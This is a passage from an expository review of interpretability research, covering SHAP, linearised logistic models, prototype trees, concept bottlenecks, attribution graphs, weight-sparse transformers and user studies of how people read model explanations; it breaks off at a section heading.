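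The email tree and the email formula show what this excludes. We code "reads" as 1 and "skips" as 0, and apply SHAP to both models' predictions for the short follow-up from a known author, with the same baseline as before. Averaging over the six orders in which the features can be switched gives 5/6 for length, −1/6 for the thread and 1/3 for the author, which add up to 1. Both models get the same contributions because they agree on every email. The tree tests one feature at a time and stops at a leaf, while the formula always adds three numbers, but the contributions don't show which of them made the prediction.

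SHAP gives the thread −1/6 even though the thread test is redundant for this email. This is because in one of the six orders, switching to a follow-up turns "reads" into "skips" before the author becomes known. The sufficient reason leaves the thread out, which is also correct because it addresses a different question.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on a method's accounting. It rules out explanations that leave out part of the output, but a method that assigned the whole difference to one randomly chosen feature would also pass.

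### Experts who saw the coefficients

In a scoring formula, unlike in a black box, the contributions are the model's actual steps. Dervovic and colleagues at JPMorgan tested whether people can use these contributions by sending a questionnaire to 101 of the bank's AI researchers and practitioners. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training questions and answered enough of the others to be included in the analysis.

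Each question showed two small models, A and B, with a base and two coefficients each. B was a logistic regression and A was a simplified version of it, but the respondents did not know this. They saw an input, both models' outputs for it, and a new value for one of the two features. For each model, they had to say whether the output would increase or decrease, and whether the change would be about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with "don't know" allowed for the size. Three training scenarios showed how the outputs moved as a feature changed by increasing amounts, and six test scenarios followed.

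Respondents could usually work out the direction of the change, since it depends only on the sign of the coefficient and whether the feature went up or down. They did slightly better with the simplified model than with the logistic regression, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the gap was 23 to 50 points. The most common answer for the logistic regression was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few answers were right. Most answers for the simplified model were right.

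The participants build models for a living, and each model had only two features. But they saw the coefficients without the logistic function, which is the last step of the decision trace. The experiment therefore shows that coefficients alone don't let experts predict changes in probability. It didn't test how they would have done with the full formula and a calculator, though they would still have had to convert each probability to odds, multiply, and convert back.

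The respondents also seemed unaware of how much the simplified model had helped them. Most said neither model was easier to use, and only one chose the logistic regression. Dervovic and colleagues suggest that systems should give people a way to check that they have read an explanation correctly, because many who had read one correctly were not confident that they had.

### The linearised model

The simplified model replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

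probability = ½ + score/(2α), where α is about 2.6.

Dervovic and colleagues prove that this approximation has the smallest squared error of any made of three straight pieces. It requires no retraining, and a one-unit change in score now always changes the probability by about 19 percentage points, until the probability reaches 0 or 1.

In their example, Alice has a risk of 10% and Bob has a risk of 25%. Both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61 and wonder what would happen if that feature went up by one. Under logistic regression, Alice's risk would rise to 36% and Bob's to 62.5%, which would move Bob past the 50% threshold for high risk. In the linearised model, both risks would rise by 31 percentage points, Alice's to 41% and Bob's to 56%. Only Bob becomes high-risk under either model, but with the linearised model they can work this out by addition.

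The change reduces accuracy only slightly. Dervovic and colleagues measured how well models ranked risky cases above safe ones in lending and bankruptcy datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that linearising lowered the score by at most 0.003 across the datasets. The probabilities also became slightly less well calibrated, meaning they matched the actual frequencies less closely.

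The cut-offs are a bigger problem, because the linearised model rounds every risk below about 7% down to 0% and every risk above about 93% up to 100%. For the second email user, the +0.8 should add 15 percentage points, but the model predicts 0% without the known author and 2% with it, so a reader who trusted the coefficient would be wrong again. On data from Lending Club, a loan company, around 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models were exactly 0% or 100%, so this can affect most of the people who get an explanation. Dervovic and colleagues say that the method may not be suitable where differences such as that between 97% and 99.99% matter.

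A logistic model's explanation might confuse readers less if it stated the unit of its contributions and showed the probability with and without each feature, though the study did not test this. Readers would then at least know that "+0.8" isn't a number of percentage points.

### What people read into four kinds of explanation

Readers can also misjudge which questions an explanation answers. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this in an online experiment with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression with seven features, and the others saw explanations of a decision tree that used three. Everyone saw four kinds:

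- The model itself, as a drawing of the tree or as an equation with a table of coefficients.
- A bar chart of feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- A decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed.
- A counterfactual, which gives values that would have changed the person's prediction. In one example, a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have led to a prediction of low risk.

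All four explanations were faithful, because the researchers derived them from models they could inspect directly. Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows how much the model uses BMI and insulin, but not whether raising them would raise the predicted risk.

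When the explanation gave enough information to determine whether the statement was true, 85% of participants answered correctly with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time. The model itself was the most complete of the four explanations, but it did not help these readers much. Despite this completeness, participants tended to rate it as hard to understand and its detail as less sufficient than that of the bar chart or the decision surface.

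Participants did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". Even for the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% got it right. They should have chosen "cannot infer" for four of their eight statements, but they chose it fewer than two times on average. For the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

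Xuan and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are also more misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-read explanations in general. Only the counterfactual differed significantly from the others on the unsettled statements, and the bar chart and decision surface were not significantly worse than the model itself. Each kind of explanation also came with its own statements, so their wording may account for some of the differences. "Cannot infer" is also a debatable answer for the model itself, because a patient reader could calculate a good deal about a feature's effect from the equation or tree.

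A correct answer about what a chart shows is poor evidence that the reader knows the chart's limits. Participants who understood more of the settled statements did not do significantly better on the unsettled ones. Xuan and colleagues doubted that listing the limits would be enough, since there are too many to list and people might not know how to apply them. They suggested pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps.

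### Telling people where an explanation ends

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested both approaches in *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026). A neural network scored applications for a higher credit limit on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 needed for approval. One of the explanations was a SHAP chart showing how much each feature raised or lowered an applicant's score.

They first interviewed nine people. All nine could tell from the chart which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four also took the sign of a contribution as evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must be too low and needed to go up.

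A feature's contribution doesn't show an applicant which way to change that feature, even when it comes straight from a scoring formula. It gives the height of the feature's curve at one point, not the slope. Suppose a GAM gives −0.5 for having no loans, +0.3 for three loans and −0.4 for ten. An applicant with no loans and an applicant with ten both see a negative contribution. Moving to three loans would help both of them, but the first would need more loans and the second fewer.

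Showing the interviewees several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some used a second explanation to confirm what they had wrongly concluded from the first. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations did not reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their original inference.

The main experiment had 316 participants. Each saw either the SHAP chart or a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

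- The explanation only, with a short note on what it shows.
- Scope disclosure, in which a chatbot answered questions and said when the explanation could not settle one, and why.
- The full Explanation Navigator, in which the chatbot did the same and then presented another explanation that could answer the question.

Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. They then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

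| Condition | SHAP chart: settled questions right | SHAP chart: unsettled questions right | Curves: unsettled questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Scope disclosure | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Explanation Navigator | 80% | 66% | 61% |

With the SHAP chart, the chatbots raised scores on the settled questions, which suggests that they did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the benefit may have come from extra practice, since the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The exact figures also need some caution, because the paper gives an overall accuracy of 49.3% for people who saw only the SHAP chart, while its separate results for the two types of question imply about 44%.

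The experiment supports telling readers about a limit of the explanation when they ask a question it can't answer, and then answering from another source. The researchers, who used a language model to sort the questions, estimated that 77.5% of what participants asked was beyond the explanation they were shown. A printed list of limits might also work, but none of the three groups received one. The note in the explanation-only condition described what the explanation showed, which was clearly not enough.

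Participants also rated whether the explanation was "sufficiently detailed". For the SHAP chart, the scope disclosure group gave significantly lower ratings than people who had seen only the explanation. Both groups saw the same type of chart, so Xuan and colleagues suspect that the disclosure made people more aware of what the chart left out. Ratings were higher again with the full Navigator, which supplied some of the missing information. Ratings of the curves did not differ significantly between groups, so the effect may not be general. But a company that used ratings of the SHAP chart's detail to decide whether to include the disclosure would leave it out, and its users would then recognise the chart's limits 29% of the time instead of 50%.

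## Neural networks built to explain themselves

Email trees and scoring formulas work with facts that people already have words for, such as the length of an email, but a photo is a grid of pixels. A tree could test whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6, but a complete trace of such tests wouldn't help a reader understand the prediction. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic with millions of learned numbers, called weights. Some researchers have tried to combine neural networks with these simpler models, so that a network works out the facts and a tree or a sum makes the prediction from them.

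### ProtoTree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, built a decision tree called ProtoTree on top of a neural network. Their main test was to recognise 200 bird species in photos. Each node of the tree stores a prototype, which stands for a small patch of a training photo, and tests whether the new photo contains something similar:

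1. The network turns the photo into a grid of 7 × 7 positions and describes each position with a list of 256 numbers.
2. The prototype at the top node is also a list of 256 numbers. The program finds the grid position whose list is closest to it.
3. It converts the distance d into a similarity, e^−d, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
4. If the similarity is above 0.5, the prototype counts as present and the photo goes right. Otherwise it counts as absent and the photo goes left.
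5. The same happens at the next node, until the photo reaches a leaf that names a species.

Each prototype is a list of 256 numbers, which a reader can't interpret. After training, the program therefore replaces each prototype with the closest list from a training photo and shows the patch that list came from. The replacements were so close to the originals that accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

During training the tree is "soft", meaning every photo goes down both branches at each node. With a similarity of 0.9, the right branch gets a weight of 0.9 and the left branch 0.1. A leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, and all the leaves contribute to the prediction. Because the prediction doesn't follow a single path, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert tried two ways of choosing one. Following the branch with the larger weight at each node, as in step 4, gave the same prediction as the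 soft tree for 98.7% of test photos. Choosing the leaf with the largest weight did so for 99.9%.

The small difference in agreement matters less than whether each path is complete. The step-by-step method gives a path containing every test that determined the prediction, but the largest-weight method compares all the leaves before picking one, and its path doesn't show that comparison.

Every photo gets a path through the tree, with 8.3 tests on average and at most nine. Pruning reduced the tree from 511 prototypes to 202. ProtoPNet, an earlier model, classifies the same birds with 79.2% accuracy by adding up similarity scores for 2,000 prototypes.

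In one example, the tree classifies a bird as a Scarlet Tanager because the photo has a red chest and a black wing and lacks a black stripe near the eye. The researchers wrote those descriptions after looking at the patches, and the model has only the patches and their numbers. Some patches show background. The path for a White-breasted Nuthatch includes a piece of sky, and another node uses a green leaf to tell a Gray Catbird from a Black Tern, which the training photos usually show against sky or water. An advantage of showing the path is that a reader can spot this kind of mistake.

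The path doesn't show why the network found two patches similar. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert acknowledge that people may judge similarity differently from the model, and that it isn't always clear why a photo matched. The match could be due to colour or shape. In a deep network, a grid position can also respond to pixels well outside the displayed patch. The email trace would have a similar gap if it included the step "author is known" but nobody could read the program that determined which authors were known.

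### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an ordinary image network with a tree. That layer normally holds one list of weights for each class. A clustering program pairs the classes with the most similar lists, then pairs the groups, until it has built a tree. Each inner node gets the average of the lists below it. To classify a photo, the model compares the network's description of the photo with the lists of the children at each node, and gives each child a probability. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. Further training makes the network better at these intermediate decisions.

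This costs little accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, one such tree scored 76.6%, compared with 77.2% for the original network.

The resulting explanations, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", use words from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A node with "dog" and "cat" below it is named after their closest shared category, "mammal". But the clustering reflects how the network separates the photos, and may well group birds with planes because both appear against the sky. WordNet has no category for "things seen against the sky", so the name of such a node wouldn't describe what it tests.

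The path can also look odd, because the model picks the class with the highest product of probabilities. Suppose the top node gives "animal" 55% and "vehicle" 45%. If the most likely animal has 40% within its branch and "truck" has 95% within the other, the products are 22% and 43%, and the model predicts "truck". A reader who sees only "vehicle (45%), truck (95%)" can't tell why the predicted class is in the less likely branch.

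### The HIVE study

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 online studies, with 50 participants each, to test whether people can use explanations like these. Most of the 950 participants knew little about machine learning. The studies covered ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two kinds of heatmap, which colour the regions of a photo that count towards a class. One heatmap came from GradCAM, a post-hoc method. The other came from BagNet, a model that scores small regions of the photo separately and adds up the scores.

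Participants did one of two tasks:

- In the agreement task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right.
- In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the right one.

The main photos showed birds, and participants never saw the names of the species, so they had to rely on the explanations.

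Kim and colleagues had to shorten the explanations from the prototype models. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source photos, heatmaps, scores and weights. Participants mainly saw the pairs of matching patches and rated how similar each pair was. The full ProtoTree, with up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version, participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes, then made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photo. Their answers led to one of four species.

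| | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | BagNet | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accepted | 66.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 72.4% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 62.8% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Correct choices among four options, when the model was right | 33.8% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last row. With ProtoTree, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, so its explanations hardly helped them detect errors. ProtoPNet did better, but people still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

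Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems plausible. They also say that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but the study can't establish this because it had no group without explanations. (With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge.) People who tend to say yes to whatever a computer shows them would have produced similar numbers.

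The tree structure probably did not cause the trouble with ProtoTree, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice decision tree. In another version of the agreement task, they had to point out the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They were right about the prediction 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

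A better explanation is that people didn't see the similarities the model computed. The correlation between their ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was 0.06, which is close to none. For ProtoPNet the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, but neither was statistically significant. A correlation as strong as −0.52 normally misses significance only when there are few data points, so these figures are weak evidence, but they give no sign that people and the model agreed. Participants could follow the logic of a path, but they had no good way to check whether its steps were true of the photo.

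BagNet had a different problem: participants often couldn't tell which class it had predicted. Its heatmaps are additively complete and it predicts the class with the highest total, so the most strongly coloured of the four heatmaps shows its prediction. Yet participants identified the prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the totals were too close to compare by eye.

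*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which produces unreliable answers and may have weakened the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores. It also objects that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, so participants did not see the process the model used. The second objection is fair, because a reader who knew that a test had barely passed might have trusted the prediction less. HIVE's results therefore apply to shortened explanations. But Kim and colleagues shortened ProtoTree's explanations because people could not cope with the full version, which suggests that the full version would not do well either.

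Participants rated their own understanding at 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". After they saw their results, the rating fell to 3.5. They still said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Why another set of surveys found a benefit

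Wan and colleagues ran their own surveys on neural-backed trees and reported that people recognised the model's mistakes nearly three times as often with the trees as with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the output. Each respondent saw three photos and had to say which one the model had misclassified. The explanation was either the tree's path without its last step or a saliency map with class probabilities. Respondents chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with the saliency map.

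Picking one of the three photos at random would give about 200 right answers. The tree group beat that by only 37, so most of the threefold difference comes from the saliency group doing far worse than guessing. Wan and colleagues describe the task as nearly impossible with saliency maps, but people who were only guessing would have got about 200 right, not 87. Something in the maps probably steered people away from the misclassified photo.

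The tree's score was also limited because about 37% of its errors happen at the last step, which respondents didn't see. If the survey photos were typical, someone who caught every visible error and guessed the rest would have got about 450 right. Respondents scored much closer to chance than to 450.

In another survey, people classified photos so blurred that only 27.2% of answers were right. With the predictions and explanations of both the tree and an ordinary network, this rose to 42.5%. The two models disagreed on every photo. Each was right on 30% of the photos, and both were wrong on the other 40%. People did better than they would have by always following one model, so the information helped. But they agreed with the tree in 52% of their answers, although it was right only 30% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this agreement as improved trust, but some of it must be overreliance.

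A third survey asked people which explanation they trusted more when both models made the same prediction. Of the 374 who chose one over the other, 65.9% preferred the tree's explanation. The figure was 73.5% for photos that both models had misclassified. This preference is a problem if it makes people more willing to trust wrong predictions.

HIVE and these surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. HIVE used birds that most people can't identify and hid their names, while the neural-backed trees sorted everyday objects using words. Anyone can see that a photo of a truck doesn't show an animal, so a path that starts with "animal" reveals the error, but few people can say whether two patches of wing are similar enough. The comparisons also differed. HIVE compared people's performance with chance, while Wan and colleagues mostly compared their own method with saliency maps, a very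 weak baseline. Compared with chance, their method for finding errors has a small benefit.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Captions written after training may not fit what a model learned. To avoid this, people building a concept bottleneck model choose the concepts before training, such as "red throat" and "long beak", and label the training photos with them. A neural network learns to score each concept, and a simple formula or tree makes the prediction from the scores alone. The explanation consists of the scores and how the formula or tree used them.

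The weak point is a concept's score, which can carry information that isn't part of the concept. This is called leakage. Suppose the email user reads short emails only if they contain a question, and we build a bottleneck model that has "short" as one of its concepts but has no concept for questions. Training rewards correct predictions, so the network may learn to score short emails at 0.95 if they contain a question and at 0.85 if they don't. The last step can then predict "reads" whenever the score is above 0.9. A person who checked the concept would call both scores correct, because both emails are short.

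For a short email without a question, the trace would be:

1. "Short" has a score of 0.85.
2. The score is below 0.9, so predict "skips".

Both steps are faithful, and the explanation leaves out nothing from the last stage of the model. But a reader would conclude that the email was too long, when the actual reason was that it contained no question.

We could test for this by setting the score to 1 for every short email. If many predictions change, the score carried information besides length. Rounding all scores to 0 or 1 would also remove this leak, but the model would lose the information about questions and make more mistakes. Rounding would not remove every leak, because a network could still learn to label some short emails as long.

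Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Margeloiu and colleagues, which found that the concepts learned by bottleneck models did not match the real-world concepts they were named after. A reader therefore needs evidence that the scores measure the named concepts before relying on a trace made from them.

Another approach leaves the original network unchanged and looks for concepts in its internal numbers. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use this approach to find sufficient reasons made of concepts. To test a set of concepts, a program erases the others in different combinations. For some photos of ships, "harbour" was enough, which suggests that the model may rely on the surroundings.

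With n other concepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one check by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original. They give some evidence for this assumption, and also acknowledge that erasing one concept can in practice change the strength of others, so here too a concept's name may not describe everything the program removed.

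### Attribution graphs and their error terms

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and blocks called MLPs, which transform the information at each position. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so listing the active neurons doesn't explain much.

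*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to train a substitute for a model's MLPs. The substitute is made of units called features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, and only about a hundred are active for each token. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. This explanation is post-hoc, but it is meant to show the steps of the computation.

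When Ameisen and colleagues ran the model with the substitute in place, its most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the figure might be higher for ordinary text. Rudin's objection to imitations still applies, because for half of these prompts the substitute would be explaining a different prediction from the original model's.

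To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. It keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and adds an error term at each MLP, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the substitute's. The corrected version's output therefore always matches the original model's. They draw it as an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The connections into a feature add up exactly to its input.

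Suppose a feature has an input of 2.0, with 0.9 from a word in the prompt, 0.5 from an earlier feature and 0.6 from an error node. The parts add up to the total, but 30% of it comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a reader can't trace them back any further. Additive completeness holds however large the errors are, but a graph's completeness score measures the share of incoming influence that comes from tokens and features instead of errors (70% for this feature). The score gives more weight to nodes that matter more to the output.

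In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote its first letter to "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention. The graph shows what information attention moved but not why, so a real cause can be missing even when the error terms are small.

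The graphs are also very large, and even one for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the less influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a researcher has to group and label the nodes before anyone else can follow it.

A program can compute a graph for any prompt, but the graph may not explain the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to their larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, so we can't infer from this figure how many prompts an outside reader would understand.

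Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the features do what the original model does by changing the activity of individual features inside the original model and checking whether the effects matched the graph. The effects generally matched, with some deviations.

### Language models with few connections

The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a person could hope to follow them.

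The model was tested on 20 simple tasks, in each of which it chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything outside it frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which in the usual units corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

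One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. An early layer marks where the opening quote is.
2. The same layer records whether it is a single or double quote.
3. A later attention step finds the marked position and copies the kind of quote to the end of the string.

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used this to predict two ways to fool it. In a very long nested list, brackets are a smaller share of the text, so the average should drop and the model should wrongly close only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment should raise the average, so the model wrongly closes a simple list with two. Both tricks worked on the full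 model, and the long list also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting new mistakes is a much harder test of an explanation than checking that it adds up to the output.

However, Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out some attention channels and neurons, which have over a thousand connections to the rest of the model. They note that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

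A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. That would help someone read the model, but a prediction depends on many weights together, so a list of their individual meanings isn't yet a decision trace.

### A language model made of named concepts

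In February 2026, Guide Labs released a language model meant to explain every token it produces. *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that users can trace any token to the text before it, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. If so, coverage is 100%. The company later argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that models of this kind become more capable and more interpretable as they grow, which would be a clear advantage over weight-sparse models.

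Some of Steerling's concepts got their names only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands that the model learned on its own, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. As with ProtoTree's patches, someone has to decide what such a concept means, and may get it wrong.

A pseudonymous forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the problem of leakage. The post interprets the announcement to mean that the model computes its internal numbers in the ordinary way and passes them through a layer of concepts just before the output, and that training pushes this layer to agree with human labels. The concern is that the concepts could look right without causing the output. A forum post is weak evidence about how the model works, but if the description is correct, even a leak-free explanation would cover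 only the last stage, not how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts.

Guide Labs says that users can suppress or amplify a concept without retraining the model. If that works, the concept has some effect on the output. Measuring how much of an ordinary prediction depends on the named concepts would require a different test. Someone outside the company would have to remove everything else and count how many predictions stay the same.

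## Following the steps by hand: experiments with rules and trees

A trace can only explain a prediction to people who can follow it. In several experiments, researchers tested this ability by giving people a small model to work through themselves. Most of these experiments used the whole model instead of a ready-made trace, so participants had to find the relevant steps as well as carry them out.

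### Rules about what aliens eat

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested rule sets. A rule set is like a rule list without the fixed order, so the reader looks for the rule whose conditions hold. The rules recommended food or medicine for aliens, a subject on which participants had no existing opinions, so they had to rely on the rules. Every question was about a different alien. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length and wording.

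Many of the same researchers then ran a larger version. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the full results, and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019) gives a shorter account.

The question below is based on a published example in which an alien that is coughing at the weekend should get fruit and grains. The other details are made up.

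1. If the alien is checking the news or coughing, it is windy.
2. If it is the weekend and the alien is laughing, the alien wants dairy or vegetables.
3. If it is the weekend and windy, the alien wants fruit and grains.

A dictionary beside the rules lists the foods in each group, so a participant can look up that mango is a fruit and rice is a grain. Now suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. Participants could face three tasks:

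- Verification: the recommendation is mango and rice, and the participant has to say whether the alien will be satisfied. The alien is coughing, so by line 1 it is windy. Line 2 doesn't apply, because the alien isn't laughing. Line 3 does, and mango and rice are a fruit and a grain, so the answer is yes.
- Simulation: there is no recommendation, and the participant has to choose the food. The same steps lead to fruit and grains.
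- "What if": the participant has to say whether the alien's satisfaction with mango and rice would change if it were laughing instead of coughing. It would no longer be windy, so line 3 would stop applying and line 2 would start. Mango and rice are neither dairy nor vegetables, so the answer is yes.

Narayanan and colleagues used only verification, while Lage and colleagues used all three tasks. To make the rules harder, both teams varied their length, from two to ten lines and from two to five food groups per line. They also introduced up to five new terms like "windy", and either gave each term a name or wrote out its meaning wherever it was needed. (Without the name, line 1 disappears and line 3 begins "If it is the weekend and the alien is checking the news or coughing".) Finally, they varied how often the same condition appeared in the rules.

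### Effects on time

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken by participants who answered correctly. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
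|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | (1.0) | 1.2 |
| One more food or drug group per line | (1.3) | (1.7) | (1.6) | 2.4 |
| One more new term | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the new terms instead of writing them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | (2.1) | (0.9) | (1.9) |

(The text of both 2019 papers says that length had a significant effect on time only for food. Their tables show the opposite, so the text probably swapped the two settings.)

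Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 experiment but only 8 or 9 seconds in the 2019 one, so we can't use these figures to predict how long another display would take to read. But in both experiments, a new term added more time than an extra line, and repetition added little. Lage and colleagues conclude that people who design rule sets should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new terms.

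The comparison between lines and terms isn't quite fair, though. Participants needed every new term to reach the answer, but they could skip an extra line once they saw that it didn't apply. In a decision trace every step applies, so an extra step may add more work for the reader than an extra line did here.

Naming a term made people slower, although both teams had expected it to help by sparing readers from going through the same long condition again. Readers may have lost time looking up each name's meaning on another line. Each named term also appeared only twice in the 2019 rules, so naming it could save little time. The names were strange, too. Most people would not call a cough "windy", and they had to ignore what they knew about wind to use the rule. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes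 made simulation faster. So the finding about names probably doesn't extend to a step such as "author is known" in the email trace.

### Effects on accuracy and rated difficulty

None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiment. In the 2018 experiment, two effects were significant, both for medicine. Accuracy fell when the rules had more lines and rose when they had more new terms. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully, but their experiment can't test this.

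The instructions probably explain why accuracy changed so little. Both teams told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people could take longer on harder questions. In pilot studies, time limits and requests to answer quickly made accuracy much worse, because people guessed when time was running out. Lage and colleagues expect that people would make more mistakes on the harder questions if they had less time. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who would use such rules under time pressure at work, such as a doctor with a full waiting room.

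The type of question had a clearer effect on accuracy than the rules did. In the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were about a fifth as high for "what if" questions as for simulation questions. A group that got 95% of simulation questions right would therefore get about 80% of "what if" questions right. The gap in understanding may be larger, because "what if" questions had two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

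Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation here, although it is the easier task with a ready-made trace. Lage and colleagues suggest that participants, who had the whole rule set, probably had to simulate the model first and then compare the result with the recommendation. A ready-made trace would save the reader from searching the rules, but neither experiment measured how much time that would take off the task.

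After each question, participants in the 2019 experiment rated how hard the rules had been to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Eight more lines raised the rating by about 0.4 points, and four more new terms raised it by 0.7 for medicine and 1.0 for food. In the experiment on length, participants rated "what if" questions about a point harder than simulation questions. The ratings tracked how long participants took much more closely than how accurate they were. People may notice when an explanation takes more effort to use, but crowd workers also earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may just have disliked slow questions.

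### The people who failed the practice questions

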